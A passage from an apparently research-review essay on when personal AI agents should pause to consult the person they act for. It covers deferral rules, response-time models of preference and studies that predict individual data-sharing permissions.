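A penalty for asking can correct the receipt case but not the contract case. With β = 0.2, Maya's 95% counts as 75%, which is below the model's 80%, so the agent files the receipt itself. With the contract, any positive penalty lowers her 60% and makes a pause even less likely. Mozannar and Sontag allow the penalty to vary from case to case, so a designer could make it negative wherever Maya would hesitate. To do that, the designer would already need to know her hesitation probability, q_u(x).

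Defining the right answer y as whatever Maya would choose would still miss some of her hesitations. She would then be right by definition, so the rule would defer whenever 1 minus the fee is at least the model's top probability. This is Chow's rule again, applied to a prediction of her final choice. But the agent may be 99% sure that Maya will eventually send the message to her sister, and she may still want to sleep on it first.

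Newer work has the same objective. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) minimises prediction error plus a fee, and its "expert" can be a human or another model. A better model can replace the person for that purpose, but it can't replace Maya when what matters is whether she wants to decide for herself.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A rule for hesitation needs two costs. Let C_n be the cost of a needless pause and C_m the cost of a missed one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the agent pauses, the pause is needless with probability 1 − q_u(x). If it acts, it misses a pause with probability q_u(x). The expected costs are:

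pausing: (1 − q_u(x)) · C_n

acting: q_u(x) · C_m

Pausing is cheaper when (1 − q_u(x)) · C_n < q_u(x) · C_m. Moving the terms with q_u(x) to one side gives C_n < q_u(x) · (C_n + C_m), so the agent should

pause if q_u(x) > C_n / (C_n + C_m)

If a missed pause is nine times as bad as a needless one, we can assign them losses of 9 and 1, and an agent should pause when q is above 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For the message about their father's care, Maya's q was 0.9. Pausing has an expected loss of 0.1 and acting 8.1, so her agent should pause. Tom's q was 0.05, which gives an expected loss of 0.95 for pausing and 0.45 for acting, so his agent should send the message.

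This rule uses neither the model's confidence in its answer nor Maya's accuracy. The next table applies both rules to the receipt and the contract, with invented values of q.

| Case | Model right | Maya right | Maya would hesitate | Learning to defer | Cost rule, threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a receipt | 80% | 95% | 2% | Ask Maya | Act |
| Signing an electricity contract | 75% | 60% | 90% | Act | Pause |

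Doubt about the facts may still be a reason to ask about the receipt if a filing error would be expensive.

How bad a missed pause is compared with a needless one depends on the action. If Maya can easily move a calendar entry back, the two may be equally bad, and the threshold is 0.5. For a payment that she cannot recall, a missed pause might be 99 times as bad, and the threshold falls to 0.01. The comparison also depends on the person, since Tom may mind interruptions more than Maya does.

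When the threshold is low, most of the agent's pauses in borderline cases will be needless. If q is just over 0.1, for example, the principal would have gone ahead about nine times out of ten. The agent is still right to stop if the threshold correctly weighs needless pauses against actions the principal would not have taken.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. The cost rule compares q with a threshold, so a wrong estimate can change the decision even when the agent ranks all the cases correctly. If the true q is 0.2 and the agent estimates 0.05, it will act, at an expected cost of 1.8 instead of 0.8 for pausing.

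Small samples make such mistakes likely. A person who hesitates in a fifth of cases of a certain kind will show no hesitation in five of them about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). Fifty past decisions spread evenly over ten kinds of situation provide only five of each. Tailor and colleagues used context sets of about this size, which worked because their artificial experts differed sharply. An agent that has to distinguish a hesitation rate of 5% from one of 20% needs either more records of its principal or a good way to use records from similar people and situations.

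Borrowing from everyone equally would not work. If half of all principals were like Maya and half like Tom, a pooled model would put q at 0.475 for the family message and pause for both, even though Tom would have sent 95 of every 100 such messages without stopping.

Tailor and colleagues' method could in principle estimate q for an individual. Each entry in the context set would record a past situation and whether the person hesitated, with no separate right answer. They did not test this, and one of their design choices would have to change. When their main system had no context set for a person, it decided nearly 99% of cases itself, which they consider safe because the system has no information about that person's skill. An agent that had no information about Maya and acted alone 99% of the time would miss most of her pauses. Their other version, which fine-tunes a pooled model, starts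 from the average person. That suits hesitation better, because with a low threshold it errs towards asking.

### When attention is limited

The cost rule treats each pause separately, but a person with several agents may have many questions waiting, and answering one delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* also covers this situation. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person for it, or carry on with other parts of the task. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

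One of its results is that an agent's uncertainty does not determine when it should ask. In one worked case, two agents are missing the same fact and have the same chance of finding it in the records. The agent with nothing else to do should search first, but the one with another piece of work to finish should ask at once, because the answer can arrive while it works. Asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still the better policy overall. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's time.

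The paper also proves that no score computed from each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In its example, task A is urgent and has a 75% chance of being resolved by a search. Task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first while A's agent searches, because the search will probably succeed and leave her free for the third task.

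Questions about hesitation resemble that third task. An agent may find a missing delivery date in old emails, but it cannot find Maya's approval there if she wants to look at each case herself. When no search can help and the agents have no other work, it is best to answer first the question with the largest loss per period of delay. The paper calls the extra loss from making two tasks share one person the "price of shared attention". Here, it is the smaller of the two losses per period multiplied by the expected wait for the person. If the losses are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the task with the smaller loss waits two extra periods on average, and the price is 2.

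This price can be added to the cost rule. Suppose a pause delays other questions at a cost d, whether or not the pause is needed. The expected cost of pausing becomes (1 − q_u(x)) · C_n + d, and the agent should

pause if q_u(x) > (C_n + d) / (C_n + C_m)

With costs of 1 and 9 and d = 2, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The agent would hold a message with q = 0.2 for Maya on a quiet day but send it without her on a busy one. The formula is a simplification, because d depends on everything else in the queue.

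Taking the queue into account lowered costs in simulations. Over 864 sets of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for the person's shared attention had an average cost only 0.07% above the optimum, and 18% to 31% below those of three simple rules for when to ask. With 48 tasks, its cost was 12.1% lower than that of a similar policy that ignored how questions delay one another. In a trial with language model agents making purchasing decisions, its cost was 11.2% lower than the similar policy's when the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost, but the difference varied widely over the ten sets of tasks. In the model, every answer is correct and the person takes one question at a time. But Maya might approve ten messages in one sitting, which would make d much smaller.

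*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) applies a similar correction to learning to defer. Its confidence threshold has the same form as Chow's, but the penalty for asking includes the expert's fee and a term for the queue. The paper also proves that an efficient learner must occasionally consult the expert even where answering alone is best, because otherwise it could not find out if it was wrong to answer alone. The number of consultations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so a million cases require only twice as many as a thousand. By the same reasoning, an agent that is still learning when Maya hesitates must sometimes pause when it doesn't need to.

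Tiredness limits attention too. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. In the CIFAR-10H data, they found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points from the first half of their sessions to the second. Their system therefore estimates a person's current accuracy from recent right and wrong answers and defers less when that accuracy drops.

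A personal agent's pause may also achieve less when its principal is tired. Suppose Maya reads a request for approval properly with probability v and otherwise taps "yes". A needed pause then prevents the harm only with probability v, so the threshold for pausing becomes C_n / (C_n + v · C_m). With v = 0.5, C_n = 1 and C_m = 9, it rises from 0.1 to 0.18.

Taken literally, this would have the agent sign more contracts for Maya late in the evening, when she may be most inclined to leave decisions until morning. The calculation includes only two options, acting now or asking now. But if the electricity offer is open until Friday, the agent can wait and ask her in the morning.

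## What response times and postponed choices reveal

To estimate how often Maya hesitates over a kind of message, an agent needs a record of when she has hesitated. Her mail program could log how long she looked at each draft before sending it, and which drafts she put off to another day. Psychologists have long studied slow and postponed choices, and several teams have recently used response times to train models of what people prefer. But an answer can be slow for many reasons, so the agent first needs a theory of how response times relate to preferences.

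### The drift-diffusion model

The leading theory is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It describes a choice between two options, such as sending a message now or holding it. Evidence starts at zero and moves at random, but on average it drifts towards the option the person prefers. The person picks one option when the evidence reaches an upper limit, a, and the other when it reaches a lower limit, −a. The drift, v, represents the strength of the preference, and a represents caution, because a more distant limit takes more evidence to reach.

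Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version in which the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time. It gives two formulas:

chance of the favoured choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v = 0, the person has no preference, and the mean time is a². The table shows three cases with a = 1.

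| Drift v | Chance of the favoured choice | Mean time | Standard deviation of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Choices and times together reveal the strength of the preference. Count the favoured choice as +1 and the other as −1. The average of these numbers is the chance of the first minus the chance of the second, which works out to tanh(av). Dividing by the mean time gives

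tanh(av) ÷ [(a/v) · tanh(av)] = v/a

With v = 0.2, the averages are 0.197 and 0.987, and their ratio is 0.2. With v = 2, they are 0.964 and 0.482, and the ratio is 2.

Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. Someone with a drift of 2 and someone with a drift of 3 both pick their favourite almost every time, so it would take hundreds of choices to tell them apart, but their mean response times differ by almost a third.

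The ratio is v/a rather than v, so a low value can mean either a weak preference or a cautious person. For someone with the same drift of 0.2 but a limit of 2 instead of 1, the mean time rises from 0.99 to 3.80 and the ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.1. A single response time is also weak evidence, because a choice with a drift of 0.2 often takes anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 time units, and that range includes the mean time for much clearer choices.

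### What times add to choices

Sawarni and colleagues first train a model on choices alone and estimate how long each comparison should take. They then train a second model on the choices and the actual times. They designed its loss so that small errors in the first step barely affect the result. In theory, the error of a choice-only model can grow exponentially with the strength of people's preferences, much faster than the error of their method.

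They tested this on simulated people who followed the drift-diffusion model exactly. With 2,000 comparisons and caution levels from 0.5 to 2.5, adding response times reduced the squared error in the estimated preferences by 29% to 50%. The value lost by picking the worse option fell less, by 14% to 20%. They also used about 500,000 computer-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times, so none of these results show how informative a real person's response times are.

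Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used real times and fitted a separate model to each person, as a personal agent would have to. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 100 people chose between a smaller sum of money now and ten dollars later. For a choice z (+1 or −1) that took time t, the method gives an estimate g the loss

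(t/2) · g² − z · g

The slope of this loss is t · g − z, which is zero when g = z/t. Over many choices, the best estimate is therefore the average choice divided by the average time, the same ratio as before.

The researchers trained each model on a person's first 100 choices and tested it on the remaining 40 or so. Models trained on both choices and response times made errors in 6.3% of the test choices, compared with 7.5% for models trained on choices alone, a difference of about half a choice per person. Including response times also made almost 90% of the people appear more patient than their choices alone suggested.

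This is the best evidence that one person's response times help predict that person's choices. The task suited the method unusually well because every question had the same short format and only the sum and the delay varied, whereas emails differ in length, topic and recipient.

### Ranking one person's answers by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for less orderly data. It assumes only that, among comparable answers, a faster one tends to reflect a stronger preference, without requiring a particular formula linking time to preference.

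The method groups answers whose times are comparable, such as one person's answers to texts of similar length, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains a model to give faster answers higher scores, where a score is the value of the chosen option minus the value of the rejected one. An artificial entry with a score of 0 sits at the bottom of every ranking. Training the model to score every real answer above this entry also teaches it which option the person chose.

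Suppose a person answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the model gives them scores s₁ and s₂. The probability it assigns to the observed ranking is

[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

The artificial entry has a score of 0, so it adds exp(0) = 1 to each denominator. The probability is 0.42 with scores of 1.7 and 0.5, but 0.17 with the scores swapped. Training raises this probability, so it favours the original order.

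In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a model that used only choices. In the version based on the drift-diffusion model, it predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for choices alone. This gain depended on grouping the simulated answers, which came from five sources with very different speeds. When the researchers put all the answers into one group, accuracy fell to 69.9%. An agent that compared Maya's times with Tom's could therefore do worse than one that ignored response times.

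Real response times did not help. The researchers used MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged four times by workers from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. They trained models on different signals of preference strength and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark of preference judgments.

| Signal used with the choices | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 52.6% |
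| Random rankings | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Workers' own rating of the preference as slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four workers | 55.6% |

Rankings by response time did no better than random ones, and both were about five points worse than no ranking at all. The recorded times seem to have mostly measured other work, since the clock also ran while workers rated each answer on several qualities and justified their choice. Time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but, even within one worker's answers, only −0.08 with agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times might be more useful where people only make a simple choice.

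The one clear gain, 3 points, came from agreement among workers, which a personal agent cannot use because it has only one principal. The closest substitute is to ask her how strongly she feels. In this study, such ratings added 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. The times in a mail program's log would probably resemble those in MultiPref more than those in the money experiment, since Maya reads, edits and answers the phone while a draft is open.

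### When people's preferences differ

A new agent has no record of how long the person it acts for takes to decide, so it must start from other people's behavior. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people's preferences differ, choices alone can give the wrong estimate of the average preference, and that response times can correct it.

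Suppose 40% of users strongly want to see family messages before their agent sends them (v = 3), and 60% mildly prefer that it just send them (v = −1). The average drift is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, in favour of seeing the messages. With a = 1, though, only 47% of answers would favour seeing them. A model trained on the choices would estimate that the group slightly prefers not to see them, and more data would not change that, because each answer counts equally however much the person cares. Response times do reflect how much people care, since the first group answers in 0.33 time units on average and the second in 0.76.

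The researchers' method multiplies each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on how long it took, then averages the results. With a = 1, the weight is 3.0 for an answer after 0.25 time units, 1.0 after 0.5 units, and 0.16 after a full unit. The researchers prove that this average equals the average drift, whatever the mix of preferences, and that no other smooth weighting has this property. The method works even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

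The weights depend on the limit a, which the method estimates from the fastest answers. Evidence takes time to reach the limit, so very quick answers are rarer when the limit is further away. The method requires everyone to be equally cautious. If they are not, the estimate converges to the limit of the least cautious person in the group.

In simulations with up to ten million answers, the error of a choice-only model eventually stopped falling, while the new method's error kept falling. The researchers then used the same money experiment as in 2025, this time with 13,793 choices by 98 people. They drew answers at random, without names attached, and tried to recover the average of 98 individual models. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of preferences have the same balance between money and delay. The new method reached about 0.998, and the choice-only model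 levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain was small because the choice-only model was already close. It would matter more in groups like the invented one above, where a minority has strong preferences and the majority has mild opposing ones.

The average is a reasonable starting point for a new user because it gives weight to people who care a lot. But it is a pooled estimate, and nobody in the example has a drift of 0.6. Echenique and colleagues did not try to estimate any one person's preferences, so their result could help set an agent's defaults but could not help it distinguish Maya from Tom.

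### Choices that people postpone

In the drift-diffusion model, the evidence always reaches a limit, so every choice ends in a decision, but people often leave a choice unmade. If Maya opens 100 drafts, sends 80 and leaves 20 unsent, a log of how long she took to send each message omits the 20 she probably hesitated over most.

In *Choice Under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked people to imagine wanting a CD player and passing a shop with a one-day sale. They could buy or wait to learn more. The researchers varied what was on offer.

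| On offer | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular Sony at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| The Sony and a top-quality Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The Sony and an inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

A second good offer made people more likely to leave with nothing, although the first was as good as before. A poor second offer had the opposite effect, because it gave them a reason to buy the Sony. Conflict between the options made people put off choosing. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, likewise found that people were more likely to choose nothing when the options were close in attractiveness. An agent that looked only at the quality of the best offer would not predict this, so the situation x has to include the alternatives.

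People also postpone choices that waiting would not change. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine being offered a cheap holiday just after a hard exam. Among those told they had passed, 54% would buy the holiday, as would 57% of those told they had failed. Among those who did not yet know their result, only 32% would buy it, and 61% would pay five dollars to keep the offer open until they found out. An agent that bought the holiday that day could therefore be wrong to do so even if it correctly predicted that the student would eventually buy it.

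These experiments show what changes a group's choices, but little about how stable individual differences are. In every version, people who saw the same offer chose differently, and a third waited even when the Sony was the only player on offer. But each person saw only one version, so the results don't show whether those who put off buying the Sony would also put off other decisions. Both scenarios were also imaginary, so people who put off buying a CD player did not risk losing a real bargain when the sale ended.

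### When people seek advice

Advice seeking depends on how sure people feel, which can differ from how often they are right. In *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) gave 20 people a visual task with two kinds of difficult display, one with weak evidence and one with stronger but more mixed evidence. The researchers adjusted the displays so that people were equally accurate on both. People felt less confident about the mixed displays and asked for more information before answering them. They were asking for another look, not a person's opinion, but the result suggests that an agent should not infer from Maya's good record on tax forms that she no longer wants her accountant to check them.

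Mood also affects whether people want advice. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments in which anxious people were more likely to seek advice and to rely on it, because anxiety lowered their confidence. They were also worse at telling good advice from bad. Maya may therefore want advice on a form one day but not on an identical form another day, and an agent that knows only the form will not be able to predict this.

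A record of past requests probably understates how often people want advice. In *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (2015), Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer found that people held back from asking for advice because they feared looking incompetent. People may be more willing to let an agent ask for them.

Scott and Bruce (1995), in *Decision-Making Style*, developed a questionnaire that measures five styles of decision-making, including "dependent", for people who look to others for advice, and "avoidant", for people who put decisions off. Someone can score high on one and low on the other, which is a reason to predict the forms of hesitation separately. A questionnaire score could give a new agent a rough idea of how often its principal hesitates. But the score covers all of a person's decisions together, so it would not show whether Maya puts off family messages or tax forms.

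### From a slow answer to a wish to be consulted

Suppose Maya hesitates over 20% of her emails. She takes more than a minute on 70% of those, but she also takes more than a minute on 30% of the rest, because some are long or the phone rings. Out of 100 emails, 14 take over a minute because she hesitated and 24 for other reasons, so she hesitated over only 37% of the slow ones. If the agent could remove enough of the other causes to reduce the 30% to 10%, that figure would rise to 64%.

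Researchers have proposed corrections for several of these causes:

- **Reading time.** The usual correction treats the time a person needs to take in the question as a fixed delay and subtracts it. Echenique and colleagues show that ignoring even a constant delay ruins their estimate of a, and give a way to estimate both together. Sawarni and colleagues prove that their method tolerates small errors in the assumed delay.
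- **Long texts.** An agent can compare times only among texts of similar length, or include length as a separate factor in the model. In MultiPref, the first approach made the link between time and agreement weaker, from −0.08 to −0.05, because what little the times revealed was partly due to length.
- **Slow or cautious people.** Comparing each person's times only with that person's other times removes differences in speed. A personal agent does this automatically if it learns from one principal.
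- **Distraction.** Sawarni and colleagues limit how much any single long time can count. This stops one phone call from distorting the whole model, but the call still makes that email look like a hard one.
- **Tiredness.** Kaufmann and colleagues suggest comparing answers only within one working session, which would help if a person slows down from one session to the next.

Even a perfectly corrected response time would measure how long Maya thought, not whether she wants her agent to consult her. In the drift-diffusion model, the slowest choices on average are those with v = 0, where both options are equally good. Tom may take a long time to choose between two branches of a restaurant, but he loses nothing if his agent picks one. Maya may take just as long over the message to her sister because there are strong reasons both to send it and to hold it, and she would mind if her agent decided.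 None of the four studies of response times asked people whether they would have wanted to be consulted, so nobody has yet measured how often people want to be consulted on the choices they make slowly.

A quick answer can also signal hesitation. If Maya's drift against lending her cousin money is 2, she refuses 98% of the time and takes 0.48 time units on average. She would take the same average time to agree to something she wanted as strongly as she opposes the loan. An agent that learned from speed alone would therefore classify the loan as one of her easiest decisions and conclude that it could go ahead. The agent has to record her decision as well as her response time, and count a refusal as hesitation however fast it came.

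## Predicting a person's permissions from earlier answers

Maya can say whether she wants her agent to consult her, which a response time cannot show. The agent could ask her about a few specific requests, such as whether it may give a travel site her passport number, and use her responses to predict her answers to later ones.

Researchers first tried to predict people's permissions for phone apps. According to Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025), early systems grouped people with similar preferences into profiles and chose each person's settings from their profile. Later systems also used details such as the app and the type of permission. These systems could handle only a short list of data types, but an agent that books hospital visits and files tax returns keeps encountering new types.

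### A survey about a future assistant

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied the problem for agents that run on language models. They recruited 205 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and excluded two who gave invalid responses. Each person read short scenarios in which a futuristic assistant needed personal data to carry out a request. In one, the assistant needed to give a tax program the person's Social Security number to retrieve last year's filing.

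Each participant answered 20 permission questions from a pool of 65, which covered eight domains such as finance, travel and entertainment. Most questions involved several pieces of data, and five of the 20 also included data the assistant did not need. Participants chose one of four answers for each piece of data. "Always share" and "never share" were permanent, while the other two were a yes or a no for that occasion only, each with "ask me next time".

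The researchers asked about privacy first, so that people would answer as carefully as they might in real life. But they shared no real data, so a careless answer had no consequences.

In entertainment and smart-home scenarios, about 85% of people either allowed every request or denied every one. In shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. To measure consistency across domains, the researchers calculated the share of requests each person allowed in each domain, then the standard deviation of those shares. It was below 0.1 for 46.3% of people, whom they considered mostly consistent, and below 0.2 for 73.4%, which they took to mean that only one or two domains stood out. However, someone who allows 80% of requests in four domains and 40% in a fifth has a standard deviation of only 0.16, and a personal agent would need to know about that fifth domain.

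People also gave similar answers to one another, partly because most said yes to most requests. Nearly all of them gave the same answer about music listening history, but they split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details.

### How the predictor works

The predictor has two parts. The first is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reads a description of the person and a list of past decisions. The description covers age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. Each past decision includes the request, the data, the tool that requested it and the person's answer. The model predicts whether the person would allow or deny a new request and gives a confidence level. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training.

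The second part is collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film and shopping recommendations. It predicts a person's missing answers from the answers of people who have made similar choices. Suppose Maya has shared her calendar and refused to share her location, but has never been asked for her bank details. If people who made the same two choices usually refused to share their bank details, the method predicts that she would refuse too.

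Wu and colleagues used a version called LightGCN, which represents each person and each request by a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages each person's list with those of the requests they answered, and each request's list with those of the people who answered it. Training adjusts the lists to fit the known answers. To score a new pairing of person and request, the method multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. If Maya's list is (2, −1) and the list for "calendar" is (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5. If the list for "bank details" is (0.5, 1.5), her score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. With a threshold of 0, the method predicts that she would share her calendar but not her bank details.

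Collaborative filtering cannot predict permissions for a kind of data that nobody has faced before. A language model can, but on its own it uses only one person's record. The researchers combined the two by adding collaborative filtering's suggestions to the language model's prompt as extra examples. They added only the confident suggestions, which covered 35% of requests, because accuracy fell when they included the rest.

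### Accuracy against simple rules

The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 people. They split the questions into five groups and predicted the answers in each group after training on the other four. The language model alone was right 84.4% of the time, collaborative filtering alone 83.3% and the combination 85.1%.

People allowed sharing in 5,244 of these decisions (69.3%), so a program that always shared would be right more often than the model was without any past decisions (66.9%).

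Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, though, and always sharing is wrong every time the person would have refused. The last column of the next table counts 9 for sharing data the person would have withheld and 1 for stopping when the person would have shared, as in the earlier example. It assumes the agent stops and asks whenever the model predicts a refusal. The accuracies for 2–8 and 3–12 queries follow from the error rates in the paper.

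| Method | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly predicted as grants | Cost per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 69.3% | 100% | 276 |
| Always ask | – | 0% | 69 |
| Model, no history | 66.9% | 30.6% | 108 |
| Model, 1–4 past queries | 77.7% | 25.4% | 85 |
| Model, 2–8 past queries | 82% | 21.2% | 70 |
| Model, 3–12 past queries | 84% | 18.7% | 62 |
| Model, 4–16 past queries | 85.1% | 15.2% | 52 |

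One to four past queries, or about eight decisions on average, raise accuracy by 10.8 points. At these costs, however, an agent with so little history would still do better to ask every time. The model becomes clearly worth using only with 3–12 past queries, though a stricter threshold for sharing could make it worth using with fewer.

The model did worst on the data people disagreed about most. It was right only 59.1% of the time for payment details, because it predicted a refusal in 87.5% of the cases where the person would have shared them. Its caution about sensitive data suited people in general better than it suited these individuals.

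### Who is easy to predict

The model was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of people it predicted best, and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. Some of this gap is luck, since the test had only about 42 decisions per person. If everyone were equally predictable, chance alone would put the two groups at about 93% and 77%. The actual gap is wider, so people seem to differ in how predictable they are.

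Accuracy depended on how consistent a person was across domains, as two individuals show. One allowed requests at nearly the same rate in every domain, and the model was right 98% of the time. The other shared freely in smart-home, travel and health scenarios but usually refused in social, finance and shopping ones. For this person the model was right 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the pattern from one group of domains to the other. Yet the second person has more need of an agent that can tell situations apart, because one general setting would already fit most of the first person's answers.

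These are extreme cases, and the overall pattern is weaker. Among the best-predicted people, 13.9% varied a great deal between domains, compared with 22.2% of the worst-predicted. The best-predicted people also had longer histories (11.7 queries versus 9.4), which may partly explain why they were easier to predict.

### General leniency or specific situations

A model could predict people's answers fairly well just by learning that some people say yes more often than others. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more a model can learn. They asked 169 people about situations in which someone passes on sensitive information, such as a coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each situation came in nine wordings, from vague and anonymous to detailed and named, and people answered yes or no to each. Almost exactly half the answers were yes, so a model that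 always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

The researchers then gave language models a person's 54 answers to six past situations, with varying amounts of description. The results for GPT-5.4 were:

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The new situation only | 61.9% |
| Also the past answers, without descriptions | 65.9% |
| Also how detailed and how identifying each past wording was | 68.7% |
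| Also the full text of the past situations and wordings | 72.5% |

The bare answers show how lenient a person is overall, and they added 4 points. Including what the person had said yes and no to added another 6.6. This is good evidence that a capable model can learn something about specific situations beyond a person's general level of caution. However, the gains slow quickly. One past situation gave 65.4%, four gave 71.1% and six gave 72.5%.

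The model was still wrong more than a quarter of the time, and it sometimes gave general norms more weight than the person's record. In one case, GPT-5.4 predicted that a person would object to all nine versions of the coach's message because coaches have a duty of confidentiality, but the person had accepted every version.

A long record is also hard for its owner to check. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) had a language model condense each person's past answers into a short description. Their system writes five versions, tests how well each one reproduces the person's answers, keeps the best and revises it, for up to three rounds. On a British survey about smart speakers, the descriptions predicted new answers about as well as the full record did, with a twentieth of the text. In the best case they were right 87% of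 the time. The character profiles that Li and colleagues used predicted answers barely better than chance, so a description seems to work much better when it comes from a person's own decisions. The speaker survey also made prediction easier, because it asked each person about 144 questions with the same structure.

### Which requests to hand back

Wu and colleagues' predictor can also be limited to the requests it is most confident about. With a strict threshold, it was right 94.4% of the time but decided only 25.9% of requests. The person would have to answer the rest, which risks causing approval fatigue. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy at 27.3% coverage. The combined model's accuracy on the requests it left to the person works out to about 82%, so it could have answered most of them correctly.

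Flemings and colleagues use logic instead of a confidence score, so their system, ARIEL, decides a request only if an earlier decision implies the answer. If Maya let a bank have her full Social Security number to open an account, she would presumably let it have the last few digits for the same purpose. A language model ranks data by sensitivity, recipients by trust and purposes by relevance, using her past decisions where it can. Fixed rules then compare the new request with earlier ones that differ from it in at most one respect. An approval carries over to requests that are no more sensitive, and a refusal to requests that are no less sensitive. If no earlier decision applies, or if those that do are evenly split, ARIEL asks the user.

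The test of ARIEL used the same speaker survey, with 500 people and 60 past decisions from each. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARIEL decided 3,797 of 5,000 new requests and handed back the other 1,203. Gemini alone, given the past decisions and allowed to answer "undetermined", handed back only 387.

They also made Gemini answer every request without ARIEL. On the requests that ARIEL decided, Gemini did about as well, with an F1 score for approvals of 87.0 compared with ARIEL's 87.2. This score falls when a model misses real approvals or predicts false ones. On the requests that ARIEL handed back, Gemini's score fell to 69.6. ARIEL's advantage in this test therefore came from choosing which requests to hand back, rather than from better answers. ARIEL handed back many more requests when it had 20 past decisions instead of 60.

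ARIEL asks for permission when it can't infer the answer from the record, which may not be when the person wants to be asked. If Maya has approved every message to her sister so far, after reading each one, ARIEL would infer that the agent can send the next one without showing it to her.

### The answers left out

Wu and colleagues' results have the same weakness, because the researchers tested predictions only against "always share" and "never share" answers. They left out both "ask me next time" options, which made up more than half of the answers. The table shows the proportion of each answer for data that the assistant needed.

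| Domain | Always share | Never share | Ask me next time (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| All eight domains | 33.8% | 10.7% | 55.5% |

The omission also reduced the group from 203 people to 181, because the researchers excluded anyone who had given an "always" or "never" answer in fewer than five scenarios. The 22 people they excluded were those who most wanted the assistant to keep asking.

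This choice suited their goal of automating standing permissions, but it removed the cases closest to hesitation. Of the four answers, only "Always share" lets an agent share data again without asking. If the other three all count as reasons to stop, people wanted the assistant to stop about 66% of the time.

The 85.1% figure therefore applies to fewer than half of the requests an agent would face. For the rest, the model can only predict "allow" or "deny". With every tool in the study, "yes, but ask me next time" was more common than "no, but ask me next time", usually by a wide margin. Even a model that predicted every yes or no correctly would therefore share the data without asking in most of these cases, although the person wanted to be asked. Low confidence scores might identify some of these cases, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model was less confident about them.

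"Ask me next time" is also an imperfect measure of hesitation. Some people may have chosen it because they did not yet trust an imaginary assistant, and they might stop wanting questions once it had done well. But the instructions, reprinted in *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026), encouraged standing answers with a promise that the assistant would manage permissions "so you never have to decide each one individually". More than half of the answers still asked the assistant to check again.

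Other studies have similar gaps. Fawaz and colleagues and Flemings and colleagues discarded the neutral answers in the speaker survey. Guo and colleagues allowed only yes or no, so undecided people had to pick a side, and the best accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 85% or 87% in other studies. The forced choice may explain only part of the difference, because all of their scenarios involved breaches of ordinary privacy norms, which also made them harder.

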